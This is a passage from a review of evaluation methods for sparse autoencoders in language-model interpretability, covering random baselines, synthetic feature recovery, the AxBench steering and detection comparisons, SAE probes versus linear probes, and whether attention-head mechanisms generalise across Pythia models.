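In the paper's headline comparison, the baselines score 0.69 on sparse probing and 0.73 on causal editing (the RAVEL disentangle score), while the full SAE scores 0.72 on both. On interpretability, measured with autointerp on 200 latents per SAE, the baselines score 0.87 and the full SAE 0.90. But the baselines' probing score comes from the frozen decoder and their editing score from the soft-frozen one. No single baseline matches the full SAE on both tasks, and all three baselines reconstruct worse.

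The team compared a full SAE with a baseline 30 times per metric, across both models and two SAE architectures. The full SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 on probing and 20 on editing. With only three seeds, a non-significant result is weak evidence of equality. The interpretability gap of 0.03 may also be noise, since it comes from a single run with a fifth as many latents as Chanin used for the 0.016 threshold.

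On the editing test, an edit that changes nothing gets about 0 for cause and 1 for isolation, so its disentangle score is about 0.5. On layer 19 and on Llama, every SAE scored between 0.48 and 0.54, including the full ones. One baseline on Llama evidently failed to train, with an explained variance of 0.000 and a probing accuracy of 0.500, yet it still got 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the full SAE. The editing scores in those two settings therefore provide very little evidence about the directions. On layer 12, where editing does work, the frozen decoder reached only 0.554, which is much closer to the 0.5 of an edit that does nothing than to 0.720.

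For sparse probing and autointerp, a frozen encoder is a more relevant baseline than a frozen decoder. Chanin's shuffled-decoder test showed that both metrics depend only on when latents are active, which the encoder determines, and freezing the decoder leaves the encoder free to learn. The frozen encoder scored 0.638 on probing, against 0.721 for the trained version. This gap is larger than the frozen decoder's and exceeds the roughly 0.05 needed to distinguish versions with three seeds each. On autointerp, only about 30% of the frozen encoder's latents scored above 0.7, where guessing gives 0.5.

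Still, 0.638 is well above chance, even though these latents respond to random patterns. With 73,728 random latents to choose from, the best one for each concept can correlate with it by luck. Without this baseline, a reader could easily mistake a score of 0.64 for partial success.

A method that scores only slightly lower can also be much less useful. With five latents per concept, the probe on the full SAE misclassifies about 15% of texts, compared with about 28% for the probe on the soft-frozen decoder. The soft-frozen decoder's explained variance is only 0.067 lower, but it leaves 45% more of the variance unexplained. None of these metrics measures a complete practical task, such as finding a behaviour that nobody had thought to look for, so the experiments can't show how much worse the baselines would be at such tasks.

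Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a critique of evaluation methods, not a verdict on SAEs. They ask anyone who uses these metrics as evidence of feature learning to train all three baselines on the same data, use several seeds where feasible, and judge the gap to the baselines separately for each metric. This should take fairly little compute, since each of their runs took about twelve hours on one GPU.

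### How random the soft-frozen decoder is

The claim about editing rests on the soft-frozen decoder, so it matters how much that decoder can learn. A cosine similarity of 0.8 is an angle of 37°, which sounds like a tight limit. But layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions, and in such a large space two unrelated directions are almost always nearly at right angles. Let $r$ be a random starting direction and $f$ the direction of some feature. Training can then move the latent to

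$$w = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,f$$

This direction is within the limit and has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the feature. The closest of 73,728 purely random directions would typically have a similarity of about 0.09.

Korznikov and colleagues defend the baseline by showing that the chance of a given feature lying within the limit of any starting direction is below $10^{-315}$. The decoder therefore has practically no chance of pointing exactly at that feature, but an edit requires much looser alignment.

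Their own ablation of the limit makes the doubt more serious. In the table, the second column follows from the geometry above, and the last row is a frozen decoder with the same kind of random start. (The frozen decoder in the earlier table started from random directions with the same covariance as real activations, which usually worked better.)

| Minimum similarity to the start | Similarity to a feature within reach | Sparse probing, one latent | Causal editing |
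|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 1.00 (frozen) | 0.09 | 0.669 | 0.562 |

Editing performance declines slowly as the limit on how far the directions can move tightens, then drops by 0.119 when they can't move at all. That drop is three to four times the typical variation between seeds. Most of the editing performance apparently comes from a small learned component, so the soft-frozen result doesn't show that random directions are good enough for editing. Probing performance hardly changes, as expected, because the probing metric doesn't depend on the directions.

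The team chose this design because they saw an ordinary JumpReLU SAE reach an explained variance of 0.80 after 5% of training, when most of its directions had barely moved. Its explained variance later rose only to 0.86. They suspect that SAEs improve mainly through small adjustments to random directions, which they call lazy training, but they don't claim to have confirmed this.

Another possibility is that directions take longer to learn. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, reconstruction for a small transformer that does modular arithmetic levelled off by epoch 20, but the reproducibility of the TopK decoder's directions kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs. It ended at 2.44 times the level of random vectors. If the same holds for Gemma, the full SAEs may still have been learning directions after 500 million tokens, and longer training could widen their lead over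 the baselines.

### Good reconstruction from wrong directions

Artificial data can show how many true features an SAE has found, which baselines on real activations can't. A two-dimensional example helps explain why reconstruction is a poor substitute for this count.

Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, one for how French a text is and one for how legal it is. The true features are $f_1 = (1, 0)$ and $f_2 = (0, 1)$. A very French and slightly legal text has the activation $(3, 1) = 3f_1 + 1f_2$. Now take an SAE with three latents whose directions are

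$$d_1 = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}(1, 1), \qquad d_2 = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}(1, -1), \qquad d_3 = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}(-1, 1)$$

It can rebuild the activation from two latents:

$$2.83\,d_1 + 1.41\,d_2 = (2, 2) + (1, -1) = (3, 1)$$

This works for every mixture of the two features. The first latent carries their sum, and one of the other two carries the difference, depending on which feature is stronger. Explained variance is 1, and at most two latents are active at once. Yet no latent has a cosine similarity above 0.71 with either true feature. Somebody might label $d_2$ "French" because it is active on texts that are more French than legal. But steering along $d_2$ would make a text both more French and less legal.

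Korznikov and colleagues ran a much larger version with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. Each artificial activation was a sum of about 20 randomly scaled features. They trained four SAE architectures with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active latents, so every SAE's settings matched the data. They counted a feature as recovered if its cosine similarity with some latent was above 0.8.

When all the features were equally common, the BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs had an explained variance of about 0.67 but recovered almost none of the 3,200 features. BatchTopK found only 3. The TopK SAE, which keeps exactly 20 latents for each activation, recovered 99.9% of the features, so the task was possible. The team argues that TopK did better because its hard limit leaves less room for alternative solutions.

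In the second, more realistic version, the most common feature appears in about one activation in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

The failure looks less severe than those percentages suggest if features are weighted by how often they occur, which is also a reasonable measure. With the frequencies the team chose, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature occurrences, and the most common 43% for almost 99%. An SAE that finds only the common features can therefore still describe much of what happens in the data, but it won't help someone who is looking for a rare behaviour.

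On real Gemma activations, the frozen versions of TopK stayed competitive with the full one. The team infers that TopK's success is an artefact of the simple artificial data, but this seems too quick. If the standard metrics can't show that an SAE has found real features, the full version may have found them despite the near-tie.

TopK also did best on SynthSAEBench, the more structured artificial data that Chanin's audit used. With 20 active latents, the average similarity between a true feature and its closest latent was 0.64 for TopK and between 0.31 and 0.44 for the others. Reconstruction was more informative here than the paper's argument suggests. Ranking the eight tested SAEs by explained variance gives almost the same order as ranking them by recovery, with one neighbouring pair swapped. But an explained variance of 0.80 went with a similarity of only 0.32, so a high explained variance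 on its own is weak evidence that an SAE has found the true features.

### SAEs trained on random transformers

A null test can also randomise the language model instead of the SAE. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They also trained SAEs on the same models at initialisation, and on versions whose weights they replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. As a control, they fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's usual input vector.

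A language model then described 100 latents per SAE, and the team scored the descriptions with fuzzing. On the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control scored near chance. On smaller models, the random versions did relatively worse.

The control also helps check whether the language model relied on a known flaw in the evaluation. Heap and colleagues based their evaluation on Delphi, the pipeline in which Chen found that a fixed position reveals the answers. If the model had relied on that flaw, the control should have scored well too.

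Latents can detect something in a random transformer because text has structure before the model processes it. If an input is a sparse sum of features, multiplying it by a random matrix $W$ gives

$$W \sum_j a_j f_j = \sum_j a_j\,(W f_j)$$

The coefficients stay the same and only the directions change, so a token such as "file" can still have a recognisable direction afterwards. In toy experiments, small random networks also made structureless noise look sparser. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in transformers. In either case, "active on the word *file*" can correctly describe a latent without showing anything about what a model has learned to compute.

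Several SAE researchers who replied to the first version of this paper blamed the metric. In one reply, quoted in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?*, a researcher predicts that features from random networks are much worse in quality than features from real ones. A commenter adds that single-token latents are the easiest kind for a language model to describe. The thread also quotes Anthropic's first SAE paper, from 2023, which had already tried an SAE on a one-layer model with random weights. That SAE had many single-token features, and Anthropic's researchers couldn't make much sense of the rest.

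Data from Heap and colleagues support this reply. They measured how widely each latent's activation spreads over different tokens, using the entropy

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

where $p_t$ is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token $t$. A latent that is active on a single token has an entropy of 0, and one spread evenly over eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, while in random models it tended to stay low. The SAEs therefore do differ, and the average autointerp score hides the difference. Heap and colleagues explicitly don't claim that SAEs learn nothing extra from trained models. Scoring single-token latents separately would probably make the average more informative.

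The single-token explanation doesn't fully account for the results from Korznikov and colleagues' frozen SAEs. The best latents in those SAEs included one for expressions about future events and deadlines and one for words about kindness, and both concepts span many tokens. But the SAEs ran on a trained model, whose activations may already have separated such concepts.

### Human annotations as a partial answer key

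Artificial data have a complete answer key but may not resemble a real model's activations. Human labels provide a partial key for real data. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) used such labels to test SAEs for vision models. They trained SAEs with 128 to 4,096 latents on the outputs of CLIP and DINOv2, then compared the latents with labels for 312 bird attributes and 80 kinds of object.

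Their first score measures how well latents match the labels. For each attribute, a greedy procedure picks the latent whose active images agree best with the labelled ones. It then sets aside the labelled images that this latent covers and picks another latent for the rest, up to three in total. The score is the F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of the combined latents, averaged over all attributes. Untrained SAEs also score higher as the dictionary grows, because more latents produce more chance matches. The team therefore subtracts the score of an untrained SAE when comparing dictionary sizes.

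The second score, TAPAScore, uses pairs of images that differ in one attribute. If an image editor changes a bird's belly from solid to striped, the latents matched to "striped" should switch on and those matched to "solid" should switch off. The formula is

$$\text{TAPAScore} = \Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}}$$

where the two terms are the average changes in activity for the added and the removed attribute. A perfect response on the bird images scores 2, and no response scores 0. For the object images, the editor only removes things, so the maximum is 1. After automatic and manual checks, the team kept 2,933 bird pairs and 2,534 object pairs.

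TAPAScore and the matching score passed a null test that some older metrics failed. On untrained SAEs and random activations, TAPAScore fell to near zero and the matching score clearly dropped. A monosemanticity score, which measures how similar the images that activate a latent are, barely changed. CKNNA, which measures whether images keep the same neighbours after encoding, was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones.

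The two new scores don't always agree. For TopK SAEs on CLIP's bird data, the matching score improved up to 2,048 latents, while TAPAScore peaked early and then fell sharply. The larger dictionaries seem to contain latents that correlate with an attribute but don't respond when it changes. In the object data, a latent matched to "sports ball" was most active on four tennis images, one of which shows no ball.

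This null test is easier to pass than Korznikov and colleagues' version, because an untrained SAE has learned nothing, while their baselines restrict one component and train the rest. Both scores, like sparse probing, are computed without the decoder's directions. They also give an SAE no credit for finding a real concept that nobody labeled.

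## Comparisons with rival methods as evidence for state of the art

Comparing an SAE with a random baseline can show that training achieved something, but a simpler method might still do the same job better. Showing that people should use the SAE therefore requires comparing it with rival methods, and the result can depend heavily on how the researchers set up each rival.

### What a fair comparison holds equal

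A difference in scores is only about the methods if the researchers keep the other influences on the score constant:

- All methods do the same task under the same scoring rule, and nobody picks the test cases by checking where one method works.
- They learn from the same data and face the same unseen examples.
- If one method gets labels, its rivals get them too. Labelled texts that train a probe can also help someone choose an SAE latent.
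- The researchers put similar effort into tuning each method, and choose its settings on validation data.
- Compute is similar, both for training and for each use.
- Access to the model is the same. Steering requires the model's activations, whereas prompting only requires a way to send it text.

Researchers can't always give rival methods equal labelled data and compute. Prompting, for instance, needs no labelled examples. An SAE takes a lot of compute to train but then supplies thousands of latents, so the compute per concept depends on how many concepts researchers need. In such cases the best a paper can do is report the difference, so that readers can judge whether it matters to them.

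The choice of rivals matters as much as the conditions. A method that detects concepts should be compared with a linear classifier trained on the same activations and labels, and ideally also with a classifier given only the text. A method that changes outputs should be compared with prompting, fine-tuning and difference in means. For an activation oracle, the rival is questioning the model directly, and for a probe that monitors conversations, it is a language model that reads them. A paper that omits prompting can still claim the best result among interpretability methods, but most people who want to change a model's output will try a prompt first.

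### AxBench

The benchmark that Wu and colleagues released in January 2025 includes most of these rivals. It covers 500 concepts for each of four layers, two each in the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. The concepts are Neuronpedia's descriptions of SAE latents. For each concept, the training set has 72 texts that GPT-4o-mini wrote to express it and 72 ordinary answers from the Gemma model.

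In the detection task, a method scores unseen texts on whether they contain the concept. Some of these texts are deliberately difficult because they use a related word in another sense, such as "bank" in a text about a river when the concept is banking. The metric is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

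In the steering task, the model answers an ordinary instruction while the method pushes it towards the concept. One instruction was to explain natural selection, with positive feelings and enjoyable experiences as the concept. The prompted model's answer got 2 for relevance, 2 for fluency and 1 for the concept, so its harmonic mean is

$$\frac{3}{\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{1}} = 1.5$$

A 0 for the concept would have made the score 0. Lowering one grade from 1 to 0 therefore reduces the score by 1.5 points here, compared with 0.33 under the ordinary mean.

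Since the grades are whole numbers, an output can only score 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2. The SAEs' mean of 0.165 therefore implies that at most 16.5% of their outputs scored above zero on all three grades. The table shows averages over the four layers for a selection of the methods.

| Method | Labelled texts per concept | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0 | 0.929 | 0.894 |
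| LoRA fine-tuning | 72 | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 144 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 144 | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, latent chosen by its description | 0 | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, latent chosen with labelled texts | 144 | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 144 | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 144 | 0.914 | – |

ReFT-r1, Wu and colleagues' own method, learns one direction for both detection and steering. Prompting led on steering by a wide margin, although even with prompting at least one output in ten scored zero. Its lead was much larger on the 9B model, where it scored about 1.07, compared with 0.71 on the 2B model. LoRA and ReFT-r1 did slightly worse on the 9B model.

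SAEs were not competitive on either task, but the paper's subtitle, *Even Simple Baselines Outperform Sparse Autoencoders*, doesn't hold for every simple baseline. Steering with the linear probe's direction worked worse than steering with an SAE's. Difference in means beat the SAEs on average, but on the later layer of the 9B model it won on only 52.2% of concepts (counting ties as half).

Labels made a large difference to the SAEs' detection results. The two SAE rows use the same SAEs, but when Wu and colleagues chose the latent using the labeled training texts instead of Neuronpedia's description, the AUC rose from 0.695 to 0.917. So most of the SAEs' deficit on detection came from picking the wrong latent, and a comparison that withheld the labels from SAEs would have overstated their weakness. The same change did not improve steering, where the score went from 0.165 to 0.157.

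A classifier that only counts words, with no access to the model, scored 0.914 on detection. The words in a text are thus nearly enough to identify the concept, and Wu and colleagues point to statistical biases in text that language models write. The best method scored 0.942, so it gained only 0.028 from reading activations on this data. The ranking could be quite different on texts where the concept is harder to identify from individual words.

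Wu and colleagues tuned the methods with some care, trying 14 steering strengths for every concept and tuning the hyperparameters of each trained method separately. However, they chose the hyperparameters of the probe and other learned directions by their detection scores, which may have hurt the steering results because the two tasks agree so little. The SAEs for the 2B model came from the base version of Gemma, because none were available for the instruction-following version. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive training texts and the steering prompts and also graded the outputs, so the grades could favour methods that imitate its style.

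Wu and colleagues also warn that the SAEs' poor performance is partly due to their labels. The labels, which come from Neuronpedia, tend to describe single tokens and often miss more abstract concepts. SAEs could therefore still be tested again with better labels.

### The 2026 rebuttal

Jørgensen and Hansen did this in May 2026 on Gemma 2 9B. They ran tagged Stack Exchange posts through the model and recorded the share of tokens on which each latent was active. If that share exceeded a threshold, they counted the latent as predicting the tag, then scored how well these predictions matched the real tags. They then dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents with little estimated effect on the model's output, and kept the 50 best pairs of latent and tag.

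| | Wu and colleagues | Jørgensen and Hansen |
|---|---|---|
| SAEs | The ones with published descriptions | Sparser ones, with about 10 active latents per token |
| Concepts | A sample of Neuronpedia's descriptions | Tags that matched a latent well |
| Choice of latent in the main result | By description | By tagged posts and effect on output |
| Edit | Add the direction | Clamp the latent |
| Choice of strength | 14 values, chosen on 5 instructions | 20 values, chosen on 15 instructions |
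| LoRA | Trained on each concept | Scores taken from Wu and colleagues |

Apart from the choice of layers, only the top row concerns the SAE itself; the others concern how people use an SAE or what they compare it with. Jørgensen and Hansen tested the effect of the top row by repeating the steering with denser SAEs, and the results hardly changed. Clamping probably doesn't explain the improvement either, because Wu and colleagues had tried it and it roughly halved their SAEs' average score, from 0.165 to 0.088. Wu and colleagues also describe choosing the steering strength independently for every concept, so on this point Jørgensen and Hansen changed only the search, making it finer and using more instructions. They nevertheless present their separate strength for each latent as a departure from AxBench, which they say used a single value throughout.

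That leaves the choice of latents and labels as the likely cause. Jørgensen and Hansen have decent evidence for this. They reran 100 random latents with the original Neuronpedia descriptions and got about the same low scores as AxBench, which suggests their setup wasn't simply more lenient. Latents from their pipeline also steered better than random ones when both sets used their Neuronpedia descriptions.

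On several forums, the SAEs' average score on the 9B model was similar to the LoRA reference of about 0.6. This is a large improvement on the 0.14 to 0.19 that Wu and colleagues reported for SAEs on that model. The result is much weaker evidence that SAEs are as good as LoRA, because the two methods were steering towards different concepts. Tags such as "baseball" are simpler than many of Neuronpedia's descriptions, and the scores for prompting also rose when Jørgensen and Hansen switched to them. LoRA's score might well have risen too, but they didn't rerun it.

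Their procedure also selects concepts that have a good latent, but a user who wants to steer towards a particular topic can't choose it on that basis. AxBench also takes its concepts from SAE latents, but it uses a sample of them rather than the best matches.

The most useful missing comparison is with difference in means, computed from the same tagged posts. The pipeline already uses those labels to find a latent, and they could produce a steering direction without an SAE. If that direction worked equally well, the SAE would have added nothing to the steering. AxBench's scores for difference in means on the 9B model (0.322 and 0.158) are well below 0.6, but they too were measured on other concepts.

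Jørgensen and Hansen claim in their title that SAEs "can outperform simple baselines". The claim holds against AxBench's published numbers for methods such as difference in means, but prompting is simpler than any of these and still beat the SAEs. In the abstract they are more careful and call the work a partial rebuttal. The results support the narrower claim that SAEs steer much better when someone chooses the latents using labelled data.

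Jørgensen and Hansen think prompting can seem an unfair rival, since developers train these models to follow instructions. Whether it is unfair depends on what the steering is for. Someone who only wants text about baseball has no reason to care why prompting works better. But a researcher may steer to test whether a latent's direction has the effect its label implies, such as whether turning up the "baseball" latent makes the model talk about baseball, and a prompt can't test that. For this purpose the concept grade is more informative than the overall score, and on that grade the SAEs nearly matched prompting. The remaining gap in the overall score must come mainly from fluency and relevance. For example, when asked how to say "good evening" in French, one steered model answered correctly and then added an unrelated warning about excessive drinking.

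The judge adds some uncertainty to all these scores. When Jørgensen and Hansen steered the model towards "spain", it wrote a code comment in Spanish, and the judge gave it 0 for the concept. They also had a small group of students grade outputs. The students tended to be more generous than the judge on some grades, but there was no clear sign that the judge favoured one method.

### Whether interpretability scores predict steering

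Since the choice of latents mattered so much, it would help if SAEs with high interpretability scores also steered well. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* with 90 SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 3B, covering five architectures and six sparsity levels. Each SAE had an autointerp score from SAEBench and a steering score based on AxBench's procedure, averaged over 100 latents.

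They compared the two rankings with Kendall's rank coefficient. Take every possible pair of SAEs and check whether the one with the higher interpretability score also has the higher steering score. Ignoring ties,

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs that agree} - \text{pairs that disagree}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

The result was 0.298, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.42, so the more interpretable SAE was also better at steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. A high interpretability score is therefore a reason to expect slightly better steering, but a poor basis for choosing between two SAEs.

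The true relationship may be somewhat stronger than this, because noise in either score pulls the coefficient towards zero, and some pairs of SAEs probably have autointerp scores closer together than the minimum reliable difference from Chanin's audit. But part of the correlation may come from sparsity affecting both scores. Among SAEs of similar sparsity, the average coefficient was only 0.165, with an interval that includes zero. The coefficient was 0.54 for the sparsest group, with about 50 active latents per token, and negative for the two densest groups. Each of those groups has only 15 SAEs, so the negative values could easily be due to chance.

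Wang and colleagues then tried to pick out the latents that do steer. Their measure uses the model's probabilities for the next token:

$$C_k = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in \text{top } k} \log p_j$$

where the sum runs over the $k$ most likely tokens. They amplify one latent, compute $C_k$ again, and prefer latents for which it changes most in either direction. The idea is that a latent with no effect on the next token is unlikely to steer anything.

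| Latents used | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Selected by an earlier measure, the output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Selected by change in $C_k$ | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Selection clearly helped on all three models, which fits Jørgensen and Hansen's later finding. How much it improved on the earlier measure is less certain. Wang and colleagues report an average improvement of 52.52%, but the gains calculated from the averages in the table are 41%, 37% and 13%. They may have averaged the percentage gains of individual SAEs, which would give a lot of weight to SAEs with very low starting scores. They also sorted latents into tiers, tested steering with each subset, and kept the best subset for each SAE. If they chose and scored the subset on the same outputs, this would inflate the result. The comparison doesn't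 include prompting or fine-tuning, so it can only rank ways of using SAEs.

Their most striking claim is that the link between interpretability and utility vanishes once they select effective latents. But the coefficient they report for this, −0.069, relates interpretability to the percentage gain from selection, not to the steering score after selection. Suppose selection roughly doubled every SAE's score, with only random variation in the gain. The gain would then be unrelated to interpretability, yet the SAEs' steering scores would rank in much the same order as before. A coefficient near zero therefore shows only that interpretable SAEs don't benefit more from selection, and interpretability may still predict how well they steer.

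### SAE probes against ordinary probes

For probing, the obvious rival to an SAE is a linear classifier on the raw activations. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) compared the two on 113 binary classification datasets, mostly with Gemma 2 9B. The tasks ranged from spotting basketball players to judging whether a headline ran on the front page.

Kantamneni and colleagues built SAE probes from the latents of a text's last token. They kept the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression on them, hoping that a small set of meaningful inputs would help when data was scarce or messy. They compared these probes with logistic regression and four other standard classifiers, including a small neural network, all trained on the raw activation of the same token. They tried ten settings for each of these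 five classifiers.

Suppose somebody trains many SAE probes and reports the best test score on each dataset. Some will beat the baseline by luck, and a person who has to choose a probe beforehand can't know which. Kantamneni and colleagues instead imagine a practitioner with a collection of methods, who picks the one with the best validation AUC and then gets its test AUC. They run this selection once with only the baselines and once with SAE probes added:

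$$\text{benefit} = \text{AUC}_{\text{test}}(\text{best of baselines and SAE probes}) - \text{AUC}_{\text{test}}(\text{best of baselines})$$

where "best" always means best on validation data. The benefit can be negative, because a probe may look good in validation and do worse on the test. With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, the practitioner picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly.

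The team then tested harder conditions, reducing the training set to as few as two examples and making one class as rare as 5%. Neither change gave SAE probes an average advantage, although the practitioner picked them for up to 40 datasets. Flipping up to half of the training labels made the validation labels wrong too, so the team compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression and found no meaningful improvement.

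The last test used eight datasets whose test texts differed from the training texts, for example by being in another language. Here logistic regression did better than the SAE probe. This comparison is a little less fair than the others because the team chose the SAE for its available latent descriptions, not its probing accuracy.

The two lead authors had earlier reached a more favourable conclusion in a forum post, written as Subhash and Josh. Across over 60 datasets, SAE probes beat the best baseline in 27% of cases, and in 35% of cases with fewer than 34 training examples. With heavily corrupted labels, they beat logistic regression on more than 60% of datasets. The post called SAE probes a useful addition to a practitioner's toolkit. In a note later added at the top, the two withdrew that conclusion and described their results as "substantially more negative".

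The baselines in the post weren't weak. The post even picked the best of five on the test set, which gave the baselines an unfair advantage. But counting wins is weak evidence of whether a practitioner would benefit from the method. SAE probes had both their largest wins and their largest losses on small training sets, so a practitioner who couldn't predict which to expect might gain nothing overall.

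Better baselines also undercut the results that had seemed most exciting. In one case study, on a dataset of human and ChatGPT texts, the most informative latent detected a full stop at the end, which was more common in the ChatGPT texts. This revealed a flaw in the dataset, which seemed like a good use for an interpretable method. Ordinary logistic regression later proved to work as well on these case studies. SAE probes also improved when they could use all the tokens of a text, but a logistic regression with an attention mechanism removed most of that advantage.

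Subhash and Josh suggest that SAE probes generalise badly across languages because the SAEs were trained mostly on English data. One latent identified the phrase "control group" perfectly in English but didn't respond to the Spanish, German or French translations. If this explanation is right, SAEs trained on more languages might do better.

### Should performance on a task decide a method's worth?

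Kantamneni and colleagues argue from cases like these that if SAEs really help people understand models, they should improve performance on some real task that is hard to fake. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* adds that without a measurable gain on a useful task, it isn't clear whether researchers are understanding models any better. The team's own experience strongly supports this view. They found appealing, readable explanations, thought these showed that SAEs were useful, and changed their minds when plain classifiers did equally well.

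The case against relying on these comparisons is that researchers who measure only performance will tend to neglect understanding. Methods that read a model's internals take more work to develop and more compute to run than black-box methods. If both compete on one metric, researchers will focus on whatever raises it, even if nobody learns anything about the model. Prompting is the clearest example, since it did best on AxBench's steering task but doesn't explain how the model represents a concept. Conversely, a true discovery about a model's internals might not lead to a method that beats any baseline for years.

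Much of this disagreement goes away once the claim is specific. If a paper recommends SAE probes for detecting spam, a comparison with logistic regression settles the matter. If a paper claims that an SAE's latents match the model's own concepts, losing that comparison is only weak evidence against the claim. A probe learns the exact distinction in the labels, while an SAE has to describe everything in the activations with a limited dictionary and loses some information. The SAE could find many real concepts and still lack a latent for front-page headlines. But a paper that makes this claim still needs another test that the claim could fail, such as whether the SAE recovers known features from artificial data.

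The comparisons with SAEs all start from a concept that somebody has already named, and most provide labels for it. SAEs need no labels, so their advantage should be greatest when nobody knows what to look for, but none of these benchmarks measures that directly. Kantamneni and colleagues accept that SAEs may be useful elsewhere and cite a few successes, such as finding and removing bias in a classifier, and stopping a model from writing regular expressions when labelled data was scarce. Each is a single case, though, and the baselines vary in quality.

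People who agree to judge methods by performance still have to choose the task, and that choice can change the ranking. On AxBench, the linear probe was almost the best method for detecting concepts but one of the worst for steering towards them.

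## Repetition across seeds, models and data as evidence for generality

A method that detects concepts well but steers badly is good at one task and not at tasks in general. More tests can support a broader claim, but only about the kind of variation that they include. "General" can mean that a result holds across any of these:

| General across | A result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Seeds of the method | A retrained SAE has no latent like the one in the paper |
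| Seeds of the model | The same component does a different job after the language model is retrained |
| Model sizes | A mechanism in a large model is missing from a small one |
| Model families | A finding holds in Gemma but not in Qwen |
| Layers | A latent detects a property at layer 31, and none does at layer 20 |
| Datasets | A detector trained on questions about text passages fails on equations |
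| Languages | A latent for an English phrase ignores its Spanish translation |
| Tasks | A direction that detects a concept doesn't steer towards it |

Evidence for one kind of generality is little evidence for the others. Training an SAE on one layer with ten different seeds can show that the training procedure is stable there, but not that the result holds in a second model. It also can't reveal an error that every run shares.

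Reporting that a method was applied to five models is different from claiming that a finding held in all five. Researchers can train an SAE on activations from any transformer. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on GPT-2 and on a copy of it with random weights. The SAEs on the random copy could still get high autointerp scores, as in Heap and colleagues' experiments. But a large group of features that recurred across seeds in the real GPT-2 mostly disappeared in the random copy.

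### When two models share a mechanism

Whether a component that does a certain job in one model also exists in a second model depends on what counts as the same component. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) lists five ways in which two models may correspond. Its examples are attention heads, the parts of a transformer layer that determine how much each token takes in from earlier tokens.

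- Functional: heads in both models do the same job, wherever they are.
- Developmental: the heads emerge at a similar point in training, for example after 2 billion tokens.
- Positional: the heads are in the same layer, or at the same relative depth, such as halfway through the model.
- Relational: the heads interact with other components in the same way, for example by always coming one layer after heads that do some other job.
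- Configurational: the heads occupy a similar region of the space of weights or activations.

Trott considers only functional correspondence strictly necessary for calling two mechanisms the same. Other kinds of correspondence make the claim more specific, and which ones matter depends on how the claim will be used. For example, someone who wants to edit a head in a new model needs to know its position, but knowing when a capability appears requires knowing how it develops.

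He tested development and position on a very simple kind of head, one that attends mainly to the previous token. The models were four sizes of Pythia, with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. Pythia's developers have released nine seeds of each size, along with checkpoints from training, and Trott used 16 checkpoints per seed. He gave each model sentences from ten English stories and computed, for every head $h$,

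$$R_h = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n} A_h(i,\, i-1)$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens in the sentence and $A_h(i, i-1)$ is the share of its attention that token $i$ gives to the token before it. A head that attended only to the previous token would score 1.

In all four model sizes, the heads emerged at around 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens, when the highest $R_h$ rose sharply. A single curve fitted to all the models explained 95% of the variance. On average, trajectories correlated at 0.99 between two seeds of the same size and at 0.95 between two models of different sizes. Larger models tended to develop these heads slightly earlier and reach a higher peak.

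The positions of the strongest heads varied more. In the 14M model, these heads appeared in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others. Across model sizes, they tended only loosely towards the middle layers.

"Similar times" here means similar on a logarithmic scale. Twelve of the 16 checkpoints come from the first 1,000 of 143,000 steps. In the fitted curve, the rise falls somewhere between steps 512 and 2,000, a range that is a tiny part of training but whose ends differ by a factor of four. Trott also measured only where the heads attend, not whether the models' predictions depend on them, so the study doesn't establish functional correspondence.

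Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, ran a causal test on heads that help with ambiguous words. In "marinated lamb", a head that attends from "lamb" back to "marinated" can help the model identify the lamb as food. They measured how well the distance between a word's activations in two sentences predicted human ratings of how related its two meanings are. In the main 14M model, these distances explained 15% of the variance in the ratings by the end of training. Disabling two candidate heads in layer 3 lowered the explained variance by about 3 percentage points more than disabling other heads in that layer.

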